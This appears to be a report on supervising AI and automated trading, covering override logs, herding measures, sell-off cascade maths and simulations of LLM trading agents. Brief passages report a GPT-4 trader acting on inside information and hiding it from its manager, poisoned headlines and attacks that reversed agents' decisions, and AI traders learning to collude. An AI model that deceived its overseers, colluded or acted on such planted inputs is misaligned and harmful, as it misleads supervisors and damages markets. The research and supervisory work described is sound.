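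Examinations show how long people have to intervene in practice. An examiner can pick three days, including a bad one, and ask a trading desk to show who was watching each system, what they saw and how they would have stopped it. She can then ask them to carry out the stop. Examinations take a lot of staff time, so they can cover only a few firms a year in depth. But firms tend to be more open in private than at the roundtables and public consultations that many authorities also rely on. The FSB found that firms may hesitate to give details in those settings.

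Override logs are the most direct evidence of whether a person is likely to change a decision. Suppose a fund's system proposes 400 trades in a normal week and the managers change 20 of them, or 5%. In a week of falling prices, it proposes 1,000 sales and they change 10, or 1%. The managers may have agreed with the sales, or they may have been unable to keep up. If the typical time logged between proposal and approval also fell from three minutes to ten seconds, it is much more likely that they couldn't keep up.

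An auditor could test whether a low override rate reflects sound proposals or inattentive reviewers by planting a few plainly wrong proposals in a copy of the system that cannot send real orders, then counting how many the reviewers approve. Systems that act by themselves make no proposals for people to refuse, so their logs would have to record when people paused them, tightened their limits or traded by hand to undo what they had done.

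### Learning from ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT outages usually have nothing to do with the stock market. If trading during outages consistently differs from trading in the same shares at similar times without an outage, some investors were probably relying on ChatGPT. Economists call this a natural experiment because the service goes down by chance, without a researcher having to switch it off.

The working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that the FSB cited uses this idea. They found that trading volume fell during chatbot outages, and fell more for companies with fresh news, which is consistent with investors using the chatbot to digest announcements. Return variance and bid–ask spreads also fell, which they took as a sign that informed trading had declined.

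The method needs no cooperation from firms and measures what investors do rather than what they report. However, it can't distinguish people who consult the chatbot from agents that trade by themselves. Transaction reports could help to separate the two. If an outage mainly reduced trades that people decided on, that would suggest investors were using AI as an assistant. A drop in trades that algorithms decided on would suggest AI was making the decisions.

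Studying outages also has practical limits. Supervisors can't time an outage to coincide with falling markets. When a public chatbot goes down, large firms may still be able to reach the model through a separate contract with a cloud provider, or they may switch to another model. As these backups spread, supervisors will learn less from an outage, even if dependence on AI is growing. The FSB mentions related event studies, such as comparing a market before and after a new trading algorithm is introduced. Supervisors might also study the day an AI company replaces a widely used model, since every agent built on it could change at once.

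### Why LLM agents strain the records

Most of these records are designed for trading systems that are stable software. Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions behind existing rules on testing and record-keeping, all of which LLM agents break. The assumptions are that somebody has written down the logic of a decision, that the system's state is the firm's book of positions, which staff reconcile every day, and that an approved version always does the same thing given the same inputs.

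They illustrate the problem with an invented trade. On day 1 a doctored headline about an upgrade of Nvidia's shares reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. The order records show both purchases but not the belief that connects them, which exists only in the agent's memory.

The agent's own explanation of why it bought the shares is not reliable. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, act as a trader and gave it a tip based on inside information. More often than not it acted on the tip, and it usually concealed this when it reported to its manager. Rerunning the decision may not explain the purchase either. When researchers reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks, the most advanced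 models repeated themselves only 50–96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly consistent but only 20–42% accurate. An examiner who reruns a suspicious trade and gets a different answer can't tell whether the cause is chance, a changed input or an update that the model's vendor made without telling the firm.

Agents also make it harder to apply the categories that transaction reports and tags depend on. The same model may choose a trade, set its size and decide how to execute it, so the two EU fields would contain the same code and would not separate the investment decision from its execution. An agent that rewrites its strategy every day would need a new code every day, or one code would cover many different strategies.

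Supervisors who use approval records to measure autonomy also need to know whether the approver was human. Many experimental systems copy the structure of a trading firm, with one agent as analyst, another as trader and a third as risk manager. Their logs might show that the risk manager approved an order when the risk manager is a language model. In one set of attacks, researchers reversed such an agent's decision on more than 95% of the days on which an attack was possible.

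Human approvals are among the items researchers record least often. Ren and colleagues looked for five items that a reviewer would need to reconstruct a decision: the inputs and their times, the stated reasoning, the link from order to intention, the model version, and any human intervention. The most that any study recorded was three. The studies covered research systems, and firms' internal records may be better.

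In one design in the review, the agent can only propose an order in a fixed format. Ordinary software then checks the agent's identity, its mandate and any approvals before issuing a token valid only for that order. In a small test, the design blocked all 36 unauthorised actions and let through all eight valid ones. A firm that used it would also have a list of every proposal, with the approvals behind each order sent, in a form that a supervisor could count.

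The law does not yet clearly require firms to keep such records. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness but not algorithmic trading, so lenders may end up with better logs than traders. US rules on brokers' records cover the firm's books but leave unsettled whether an agent's prompts and memory count as records.

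### Adoption in late 2026

*AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in late November that nearly half of the firms in a survey of capital markets have generative AI in production, but that its autonomy remains limited. A week earlier, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while. The traders pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

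Traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they also know the work. Relationships matter most where people still negotiate trades, as with large blocks of corporate bonds, and much less on an electronic exchange, where the buyer rarely knows who the seller is. The traders were also talking about agents that would replace them, not the conventional algorithms that already execute most orders in many markets without anyone approving each one. Agentic trading can therefore be far off even though automated trading is routine.

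Cryptocurrency markets may be the first to adopt trading through AI agents. Bots already trade on crypto exchanges. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), the head of Nansen, a blockchain analytics company, predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028, though Nansen may benefit from that forecast. The technology already exists, as shown by Alpha Arena, a public contest that Ren and colleagues describe. Six leading models traded crypto derivatives with real money and chose the size and leverage of each trade. Most lost money over a short season.

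Claims about agents also need care because suppliers use the word "agent" loosely. Graham (2026), in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*, says agentic features are becoming common in capital markets workflow tools. So a firm may be able to report that it uses agents after just a software update. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about banks' claims of adoption because there is no clear definition and no good way to measure the return.

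Surveys disagree about how many banks use agentic AI. Banking Dive, a trade news site, reported on a survey of 1,100 financial executives by the consultancy Capgemini, in which three in five banks used it for loan processing and customer onboarding. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that only 45% of traditional financial institutions were even piloting it for any purpose. Different samples may explain part of the gap, and different definitions of an agent may explain more. "Loan processing" can also mean collecting payslips and checking that a form is complete, while a person still makes the decision. Capgemini found that nearly half of banks and insurers are creating jobs for people to supervise agents, which suggests that many expect humans to stay at least "on the loop", monitoring the agents and able to step in.

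Automation is least well measured in asset allocation. None of these surveys gives the value of portfolios that software rebalances without approval, or the amount that risk overlays would sell after a given fall in prices. The second figure would be especially useful to supervisors, and firms could calculate it fairly easily, since most overlays follow fixed rules.

### Which instruments to use first

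The table ranks the instruments mainly by what they reveal about value and timing, then by frequency and cost. The order is a judgement, and it applies to trading in a jurisdiction that already collects transaction reports.

| Instrument | Cost | Frequency | Value | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transaction reports and order tags | Low where they exist, high to build | Daily | Each trade or order | When each trade happened, but not how long anyone had to stop it |
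| 2. Override logs | Moderate, since firms would need a common format | Monthly or quarterly, and on request after a shock | Yes, if they include amounts | How long people took to approve or intervene |
| 3. Examinations | High for each firm | Every year or every few years | For the days examined | The best evidence on time to intervene |
| 4. Model inventories | Low | Yearly, or when a model changes | Rough ratings of importance | None |
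| 5. Surveys | Low to moderate | Yearly at best | Rarely, as usually designed | None |
| 6. Natural experiments | Low | Unpredictable | Total change in trading | How fast trading changes when a service fails |
| 7. Patents, job advertisements and similar proxies | Very low | Up to every two weeks | None | None |

Surveys rank low mostly because of what authorities choose to ask. They could instead ask for the value of trades that took effect last month without a person approving them, and the figure for the worst day of the year. Short surveys also get more answers. One authority told the FSB that simple questions helped it get a very high response rate to a voluntary survey. Surveys are still the quickest way to find firms that no other record covers, such as a fund that has just started letting an agent manage part of its portfolio.

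For lending, decision logs would come first, because in most countries the first row is missing. For each application, the lender would record the model's recommendation, the final decision, the amount, and whether a person opened the file. Monthly totals would be enough for most purposes, since a credit squeeze takes weeks or quarters to develop. The totals would have to include refusals and cuts to existing credit limits, which a register of new loans leaves out.

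## What correlation risk is and when it does harm

Better records would show who or what makes each decision, but they would not settle the second premise, that automated systems at different firms respond alike. Correlation risk is the danger that many firms take the same action at the same time, so that the effects of their actions add up instead of cancelling out. Firms can act alike for different reasons, and the usual terms don't distinguish between them. The FSB, for instance, warns that similar models and data may amplify "herding", a word many economists use only for copying others.

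### Five kinds of moving together

Correlation is least harmful when investors are reacting to the same true news. When a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates, shares become less attractive and many investors sell some. They would have sold without knowing what anyone else did. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient.

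Investors herd when they act alike because they copy others or infer something from what others do. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine 100 investors considering an emerging market. Twenty think it is worth investing in and 80 do not, so if they pooled their opinions they would all stay out. But they decide one after another, and the first few happen to be optimists. Some of the pessimists take those purchases as evidence that the market is worthwhile and buy too, which persuades others.

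In the simplest model of this process, each investor has one private signal that is right with a fixed probability. Once buyers outnumber refusers by two, the next investor should buy regardless of her own signal, and later decisions add no new information. If signals are right 55% of the time, the investors settle on the wrong choice about 43% of the time, only slightly better than the 45% error rate of one investor alone. The model assumes that the price stays fixed while people decide, so it suits decisions about building factories abroad better than the stock market, where early purchases raise the price and discourage later ones.

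Crowding means that many investors hold the same position, whatever their reasons. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, compared the holdings that 1,556 investment managers reported to the US securities regulator. The average similarity between two managers' portfolios rose by about 67% between 2013–14 and mid-2025, but by only 13% excluding the ten largest stocks. Much of the increase therefore came from a few very large companies. Crowding does harm only if the holders all want to sell at the same time.

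In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models or data. If thousands of small investors ask ChatGPT about the same earnings report, they may get similar answers and place similar orders. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) distinguishes this from imitation, because none of the investors needs to know what the others are doing.

Synchronised execution occurs when many systems trade at the same moment because their rules respond to the same trigger. It can happen even when the systems use different models and make different forecasts. For example, if thirty funds with different portfolios and forecasts each have a risk overlay that cuts exposure when market volatility passes 20%, all thirty will sell when volatility crosses that level.

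A single episode can combine several of these. Funds that use the same model may crowd into one stock and then sell it when they reach the same loss limit. It still helps to distinguish them because the remedies differ. Persuading firms to use different model suppliers might reduce monoculture, but it would not affect the thirty overlays.

### Shared views and shared actions

Investors can agree about a share and still trade differently. Four managers may all think it is overpriced, but one may sell today, another may sell over six weeks, and a third may keep the shares and buy a hedge. The fourth may run an index fund and have to hold them.

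Traders can also disagree and still trade alike. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, suggest that some institutions may have rules against holding companies that stop paying dividends. Such institutions would then have to sell even if their analysts think the stock is cheap. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe a similar effect in a simulated market where LLM agents trade. The agents all started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at about the same time and responded alike, whichever model they used.

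A supervisor who compares only firms' forecasts will therefore miss part of the risk. She also needs to know their loss limits, borrowing and mandates.

### Why a thousand traders can count as ten

Mistakes in a large group tend to cancel out if they are independent. A short calculation shows how quickly this benefit disappears as the mistakes become correlated.

Take N decision-makers who each choose how much to buy or sell. Each one's choice has variance s², a measure of how widely it swings. The average correlation between two of them is r, which is 0 if their choices are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are N variances of s² and N(N−1) ordered pairs, with an average covariance of r·s². Taking the average means dividing the sum by N, which divides its variance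 by N²:

Variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N−1)·r·s²] / N² = (1−r)·s²/N + r·s²

As N grows, (1−r)·s²/N shrinks towards zero, but r·s² stays the same. Ross and colleagues call r·s² a floor because adding traders cannot bring the variance below it.

The formula also gives the effective number of decision-makers, the number of independent ones whose average would vary as much as that of the actual group. The average of M independent decision-makers has variance s²/M. Setting this equal to the expression above gives

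M = N / [1 + (N−1)·r]

For 1,000 decision-makers and r = 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. For r = 0.5 it is 1,000/500.5, or about 2.

| Actual number | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

With r = 0.1, going from 100 traders to 1,000 adds less than one effective trader. If each trader's daily net purchases typically swing by €1 million either way, the total for 1,000 independent traders typically swings by about €32 million. With r = 0.1, it swings by about €318 million, ten times as much, even though a correlation of 0.1 is barely visible on a scatter plot.

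The formula gives every trader the same weight, so it will mislead if one fund is a hundred times the size of the others. It also can't describe a whole market, because every purchase is also a sale, so net purchases across all traders are always zero. A supervisor has to apply it to a group, such as hedge funds or systems that share a model, and then ask who would take the other side of that group's trades and at what price.

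Nor is all correlated action a risk. Ross and colleagues first strip out the part of each trader's behaviour that pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and apply the formula only to what is left. (How strongly language models correlate on that remainder is a question for the evidence on AI traders.)

### When agreement helps and when it harms

If a company's true value drops from €100 to €80 and every trader sees it at once, the price reaches €80 sooner and fewer people overpay. Herding by fund managers may have had some of this effect. Wermers, in *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices*, found that between 1975 and 1994 the stocks that herds of US mutual funds bought did 4% better over the next six months than the stocks they sold. This gap should later reverse if the herds had merely pushed prices too far. According to the literature reviewed in *The Price Impact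 of Institutional Herding* (2011), it often does reverse over longer periods, so part of the apparent benefit may come from measuring returns over too short a time.

Agreement does harm when the shared signal is wrong. The simulation by Ross and colleagues shows both the benefit and the harm of agreement. It had a single share whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. LLM agents received a noisy estimate of this value and traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. The more LLM agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value.

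The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. In a market of only LLM agents, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times its size in a market of only random traders. Because the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, the experiment is better evidence of what happens once agents share a false belief than of how easily they would adopt one.

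The same imbalance does more damage in a thin market, where few people stand ready to trade. In the simulation, the price changes each round by the average net order multiplied by a price-impact parameter. If traders sell an average of two shares each, a parameter of 0.1 lowers the price by 20 cents and a parameter of 1 lowers it by $2. Real markets are harder to describe this way because they can become thin just when everyone wants to sell.

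Trades can also trigger more trades. A sale may push the price down to a level at which other systems must sell, and their sales may force still others to sell. How far this goes depends on the loop gain, which is how much further the selling triggered by a one-unit price fall pushes the price down.

These conditions make each other worse. A false rumour in a deep market creates bargains, and somebody with cash and a different opinion will usually buy them. If the people with cash use the same model as the sellers, or have just reached their own loss limits, the price can stay wrong for longer.

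### Calm averages and rare days

Average volatility is a poor warning sign. If a market moves by 1% on 249 of a year's 250 trading days and falls by 7% on the other, its daily volatility, calculated as the square root of the average squared move, is 1.09%. Without the crash, it would be 1%. Supervisors could easily mistake that difference for ordinary variation from year to year.

Average correlation can hide just as much. Suppose 1,000 firms have a correlation of 0.01 on 248 days and 0.6 on the two days when a common trigger occurs. The average over the year is about 0.015, which implies around 64 effective decision-makers, but on the two bad days there are fewer than two. A supervisor would have to calculate the figure separately for the worst days, and there will be few of them.

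Borensztein and Gelos studied emerging-market funds and found a moderate amount of herding, which was no more common in crises than in quiet times. This is evidence against assuming that investors' behavior always becomes more correlated under stress, although those funds were not automated systems with a common trigger.

Meng and Chen compared US funds whose advisers disclose that they use AI in investing with funds whose advisers do not. Over the whole period from mid-2019 to mid-2026, the AI funds' returns moved together slightly less than the other funds' returns did. In the market falls of March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, the AI funds' sales overlapped more than the other funds' sales, by about 1.6, 4.1 and 3.3 percentage points. All four estimates are so imprecise that the true differences could be zero, though the pattern is what one would see if AI funds behaved differently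 from one another on most days but alike on the worst ones.

### The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure

The standard way to measure whether a group of investors trades alike comes from Lakonishok and colleagues. For one stock in one quarter, it is

H = |B/(B+S) − p| − AF

B is the number of managers who bought the stock on balance, and S is the number who sold. p is the share of purchases across all stocks that quarter, so a general inflow of money into the stock market doesn't count as herding. AF is an adjustment for chance.

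Suppose ten managers traded a stock in a quarter when half of all trades were purchases, and seven bought and three sold. The gap between their share of purchases and the overall share is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If each manager had decided by tossing a coin, the gap would still average about 0.12. Subtracting that leaves a measure of about 0.08. If 70 out of 100 managers had bought, the gap would be the same, but chance would explain only 0.04 of it and the measure would be 0.16. Researchers then average the results over many stocks and quarters.

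Lakonishok and colleagues applied this measure to 341 managers of American pension funds between 1985 and 1989. The average was 0.027, as if 52.7% of managers traded a typical stock in one direction and 47.3% in the other. It was 0.061 for the smallest companies and 0.016 for the largest. Managers therefore agreed most in small stocks, which usually have the thinnest markets, although they did little of their trading there. Later studies of mutual funds, which Bikhchandani and Sharma review, found averages of 0.025 and 0.034. These figures give a useful baseline for human managers, and it is low. If every stock had a tilt of 0.027, the correlation between two managers' choices to buy or sell would be only about 0.003. A tilt of 0.16 would raise it to 0.1, at which point 1,000 managers would be equivalent to about ten independent ones.

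*Measuring Mutual Fund Herding* (Frey, Herbst and Walter, 2014) shows that the measure understates herding. If 19 of 25 managers buy a stock when one would expect 14 or 15, the measure gives about 0.09, although the true tilt is between 0.16 and 0.20. The error is larger when fewer managers trade. So if AI led more funds to trade each stock, measured herding could rise even though the funds were no more alike than before.

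The measure also counts managers and ignores how much they trade, so nine small purchases outweigh one very large sale. Quarterly holdings don't show trades that a fund reverses within the quarter, such as selling at ten in the morning and buying back at two. To study automated trading, a supervisor would have to calculate the measure over intervals of minutes, using transaction reports, and ideally add a second version that weights trades by value.

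### Why co-movement alone cannot show that AI caused it

The herding measure detects that investors traded alike, but not why. They may have copied each other, as the name implies, or they may have used the same model or read the same announcement. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) made this objection to older research on herding, which treated clusters of trades as evidence of herds. To attribute similar trades to AI, a researcher would have to know how the same firms would have traded without it.

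Firms do not adopt AI at random. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) points out that stiffer competition and crowded strategies may encourage firms to adopt AI and also make their portfolios more alike. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of these pressures, it suggests using changes in the price of cloud computing, which affect the cost of adopting AI. This works only if cloud prices affect portfolios in no other way, which seems doubtful because some of the largest stocks in those portfolios belong to companies that sell cloud computing. The paper tests its approach on simulated portfolios, so it offers no evidence yet about real ones.

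It is also hard to tell which firms use AI, and for what. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, identified AI-driven hedge funds from the funds' descriptions of their strategies. The average correlation between two such funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. This seems to be good evidence against the FSB's worry, although the August 2025 draft of Chen, Sialm and Xu's paper reported the opposite, that AI funds moved together more than others.

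Meng and Chen had a similar problem. They gave the same passages from advisers' brochures to a second AI model, and its labels for which advisers use AI agreed only weakly with the first model's. The lower co-movement of AI funds became statistically significant when they used the second model's labels. The rise in portfolio similarity also depends on the measure. It was 228% when based on managers' departures from the market as a whole, but only 28% when based on their departures from the average manager.

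ChatGPT outages provide a natural experiment that avoids some of these difficulties. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study in which small investors' trades began to follow AI readings of the news soon after ChatGPT's release and stopped during outages. This is fairly strong evidence that the chatbot influenced their trades.

It is less clear whether the influence was harmful. Xiaoxue He found that during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, the part of stocks' volatility that comes from market-wide movements fell by 27.5%, while the part specific to each company fell by only 12.1%. The paper concludes that ChatGPT synchronises small investors' errors, which would otherwise cancel out. The outage study that the FSB cited attributed a similar fall to a decline in informed trading. Its published version, *Does generative AI facilitate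 investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), reports that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. Both papers could be right if ChatGPT causes overreaction for a few days but improves prices over months.

One of He's results does not fit the variance formula well. Small investors' net purchases were steadier when ChatGPT was available, but the formula implies they should swing more if ChatGPT makes those investors more alike. The paper interprets the steadiness as a sign of similar decisions, which makes sense if the chatbot keeps nudging people in the same direction for hours. But then purchases and sales should also have been more lopsided while it was working, and that difference was not statistically significant.

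Evidence from outages can't distinguish people who consult a chatbot from agents that trade by themselves, so it provides some evidence about monoculture but little about autonomy. To test for effects directly, Meng and Chen want supervisors to collect when each firm deployed a model, its vendor and version, the data behind it, the decisions that used it and how often people overrode them. A supervisor could then check whether two firms' trades became more alike after both adopted the same model, and again after both stopped requiring a person to approve its orders.

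## How removing people could make trades move together

Supervisors do not yet have the records that would show whether two firms' trades become more alike once nobody has to approve them. The argument that the trades would become more alike rests mostly on theory and simulation. It describes a chain of events in which the last triggers the first, so the sequence can repeat.

In the earlier example, forty funds each hold €100 million of one company's shares. Suppose each fund runs a risk overlay that halves the holding when the share's volatility passes 20%, and a headline reports that the company has lost its largest customer.

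| Link | What happens | What a person might add |
|---|---|---|
| Same trigger | Volatility passes 20%, and every fund's software registers it | Knowledge from outside the data, such as a call to the company that shows the headline is false |
| Same rule or model | Each system concludes that it should sell half | A differing judgement, for instance that the shares are now cheap |
| No delay | The orders go out within seconds | Delay, while somebody reads the proposal |
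| Joint selling | Orders worth €2 billion reach a market that normally trades €500 million a day | Refusal, or a smaller order, after a broker warns that buyers have disappeared |
| Price fall | The sellers use up the best offers and accept worse ones | A purchase by somebody with cash and a different view |
| New trigger | The fall takes other funds past their own limits | A decision to suspend a limit |

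In practice, having people involved may not stop funds from trading together. Delay helps if people take different lengths of time, because their orders are then spread out, or if buyers arrive in the meantime. If all forty risk committees meet at four o'clock, the funds will still sell together soon afterwards. Judgement helps only if the managers disagree with each other, and their right to refuse trades has no effect if they always approve them.

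People's knowledge from outside the data is probably the hardest to replace. Software that uses only prices can't distinguish a false rumour from a real loss. An LLM agent could compare a headline with other reports, but agents that all rely on the same reports may make the same mistake.

To refuse a trade sensibly, a person also has to understand why the system proposed it. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier doubts this will always be possible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes "asymmetric understanding", in which AI agents learn how humans think and respond while humans can't reliably anticipate the agents. A reviewer in that position could still delay a sale, but would have little basis for choosing which sales to stop.

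### How a 2% fall becomes 10%

How much damage the chain does depends on its loop gain, k. If bad news lowers the price by d, the first round of selling lowers it by another k·d. That fall triggers a second round, which takes off k²·d, and so on:

Total fall = d + k·d + k²·d + k³·d + …

Multiplying both sides by k and subtracting the result from the original line cancels every term on the right except d. So (1−k) × total fall = d, and

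Total fall = d / (1−k)

This holds only if k is below one. At one or above, the rounds never shrink and the sum has no limit.

With k = 0.8, an initial fall of 2% triggers selling that takes off another 1.6%, then 1.28%, then about 1%, and so on, for a total fall of 10%. If reviewers hold back a third of the selling in every round, k drops to about 0.53 and the total fall to about 4.3%. Holding back a third of the selling removes more than half of the fall because the reductions compound from one round to the next.

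Reviewers matter much less when the loop gain is low. With k = 0.2, the same news causes a fall of 2.5%, and reviewers who hold back a third of the selling reduce it only to 2.3%. Reviewers can also make the fall worse. If they are frightened and add a tenth to the machines' selling when k is 0.8, the loop gain rises to 0.88 and the price falls by nearly 17%.

Supervisors could in principle estimate k from its parts. Kohli (2026) derives k in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* for a rule that sells shares as losses mount. For example, a client has a €100 portfolio and never wants it to fall below €80. The rule keeps three times the €20 cushion, or €60, in shares. If share prices fall by 1%, the shares are worth €59.40 and the cushion is €19.40, so the rule allows only €58.20 in shares and sells €1.20.

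Suppose portfolios like this equal 10% of the stock market's value, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%. After a 1% fall, the portfolios following the rule sell 0.12% of the market, which lowers prices by another 0.6%, so k is 0.6. k would reach one if the portfolios grew to about 17% of the market, which Kohli calls the critical share.

In real cascades, the effect of each extra sale on the price varies, whereas the formula assumes it is constant. Large orders usually move the price less per share than small ones, which lowers k as the selling grows. But in a panic, buyers withdraw, which raises k.

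The formula doesn't include time. If a sale's effect on the price is permanent, funds that sell slowly push the price as low as funds that sell at once, only later. Selling slowly reduces the fall when new buyers absorb some of the selling as it happens. Kohli's calculations suggest that the benefit can be modest: if the market absorbs 5% of the outstanding imbalance each day, spreading a sale over ten days lowers its peak effect on the price by about 20%.

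### The gain from selling first

The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) used game theory to study what happens when funds take each other's behaviour into account, which the funds described so far do not. According to Kohli's summary, they found that AI makes crises faster and more severe because of speed, common data and "strategic complementarities", meaning that each firm gains more from an action if others take it too.

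A simple game shows how these three can work together. Two funds each hold bonds worth €100 million. If both hold, each still has €100 million. If one sells, it gets €97 million and leaves the other with bonds worth €90 million. If both sell at once, each gets €94 million. They do best together by holding, but each can expect to do better by selling if it thinks the other is more than 43% likely to sell.

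When both funds use the same data, each can be more confident about what the other has seen. If both systems receive the same warning at the same moment, each can infer that the other is now considering a sale, which is itself a reason to sell. Faster trading also removes the chance to wait for more information. When both funds need a committee's approval to sell, a manager who is unsure can spend an hour finding out what the other fund intends, knowing that the other fund can't sell in that hour either.

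Common data can also keep a market calm. If both systems receive the same reassuring report, each can assign a higher probability to the other holding its position. The theory therefore predicts that markets will stay steady for longer and then move more suddenly, not that selling will increase every day.

The game also suggests why firms might remove people even if everyone would be better off keeping them. A fund whose committee takes an hour to approve a sale will sell last if its rival uses software that needs no approval. It loses €10 million while the rival loses €3 million, and its shareholders may well question the need for a committee. People also race each other without automation, as they do in bank runs, but automation shortens the race.

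### Jonathan Hall's trading agents

Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech in May 2024 about what might happen if neural networks chose and carried out trading strategies themselves. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), which he described as an extended thought experiment, he imagined two such systems called Val and Flo.

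Val estimates an asset's value, buys when the price is below it and sells when the price is above it. It reads more and reacts faster than any human, so it earns more, and investors move their money from human traders to Val. Hall had seen this on a small scale. Early in his career, traders competed to react first to economic data such as US employment figures, but he said nobody sensible now thinks a person can make money that way.

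Up to a point this makes prices more accurate, but Hall worries that it also makes the market brittle. Human traders can each absorb only part of the available information, so they look at different parts and disagree. Once the industry settles on the best way to build a model, and the models can read all of that information, he expects investors to have little reason to fund alternatives.

When too many traders follow one strategy, its profits shrink, which should reward anyone who tries something else. But Hall argues that firms borrow more to keep their returns up, which makes them more vulnerable when conditions change. He compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders that nearly collapsed in 1998. The comparison is fair on crowding and borrowing, but people ran that fund and its imitators. It is evidence that clever traders with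 similar methods can fail together, whether or not a machine places the orders.

Hall said that higher correlation was "not guaranteed", since systems with different data, settings and time horizons might be as varied as the people they replaced. His intuition was that they would become more alike in the medium term. He also thought new AI models might make markets more diverse at first and less so later.

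If Hall is right about Val, adding a human approver would not help much. Markets would lose many people's independent opinions, formed from different evidence, and a person who reads Val's proposal and clicks "approve" would not replace them. Hall recommended internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch because a single model might behave erratically, but he noted in the same speech that similar stop-loss practices can set off correlated selling.

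Flo predicts what other traders will do and ignores what an asset is worth. If it predicts more selling, it sells too, even when the asset is already cheap. Hall worried that such a system might learn that it profits most from instability and start to amplify shocks. The behaviour would appear only during a shock, so nobody would notice it on an ordinary day.

He also warned of collusion. In a simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, AI traders that learned by trial and error sometimes earned nearly as much as a cartel would, though nobody had told them to cooperate. In some conditions they learned to punish rivals after certain price moves, and in others they all learned to trade too cautiously. As a result, prices carried less information and the market became less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price. This would be another way for trades to become correlated, even without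 a shared model. A person approving orders one at a time would probably see nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the pattern across firms.

One of Hall's proposals was to train systems like Flo to respect the regulator's rule book, then test whether they value compliance or have merely learned to avoid being caught. In a talk described in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, he called finance an obvious testing ground for aligning AI with the public good, partly because it has an established set of rules for humans.

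In 2024 Hall said he was describing a possible future, not anything he saw in markets. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Les Commons) reports that in October 2025 he told MPs the Bank still saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though he mentioned herding as a potential one. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. These are much the same dangers as in the story of Flo.

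The committee as a whole has examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The report's clearest recent example of joint selling involves hedge funds, many of which borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in government bonds. They cut their positions in French bonds, which helped push up France's borrowing costs, though the effect on other markets was limited. The report does not attribute those sales to AI.

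### A simulated market of AI advisers

Hall's argument includes no numbers. Kohli, an independent researcher, tried to supply some with a simulation published in October 2026. It covers only wealth management and models how share prices would behave if AI agents ran the portfolios of many clients.

The simulated market consists of shares in 20 large US companies, plus cash. Share returns come from 8,312 real trading days between 1990 and 2022, which the simulation reshuffles in blocks averaging 20 days so that calm spells and crashes keep roughly their real shape. The agents' trades push prices above or below the path these returns set. An order four times as large moves the price twice as much, and the effect fades as the market absorbs 5% of the outstanding imbalance each day.

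Every client has an agent that uses equations to imitate one of a few language models. To reproduce the way such models agree, each agent's forecast combines a view shared by all the models, a view specific to the model's provider and a view specific to the client. Agents also tend to expect recent price trends to continue. They shift money towards the shares they favour and usually complete their trades in a single day.

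A separate risk check runs every day. Half the agents have a volatility target, which cuts the client's holdings in proportion when estimated volatility rises above the target. For example, a client with 60% in shares has a target of 12%, so the agent halves the holdings if the portfolio's estimated volatility reaches 24%. Three in ten agents have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's exposure after a loss of 15% from the peak and restores it once about half the loss is recovered.

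Some of the simulation's inputs are measurements. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and the simulation gives it the same share of agents. The level of agreement between different providers' models comes from trading experiments by Ross and colleagues. With these inputs, the agents' combined views are equivalent to about two independent views.

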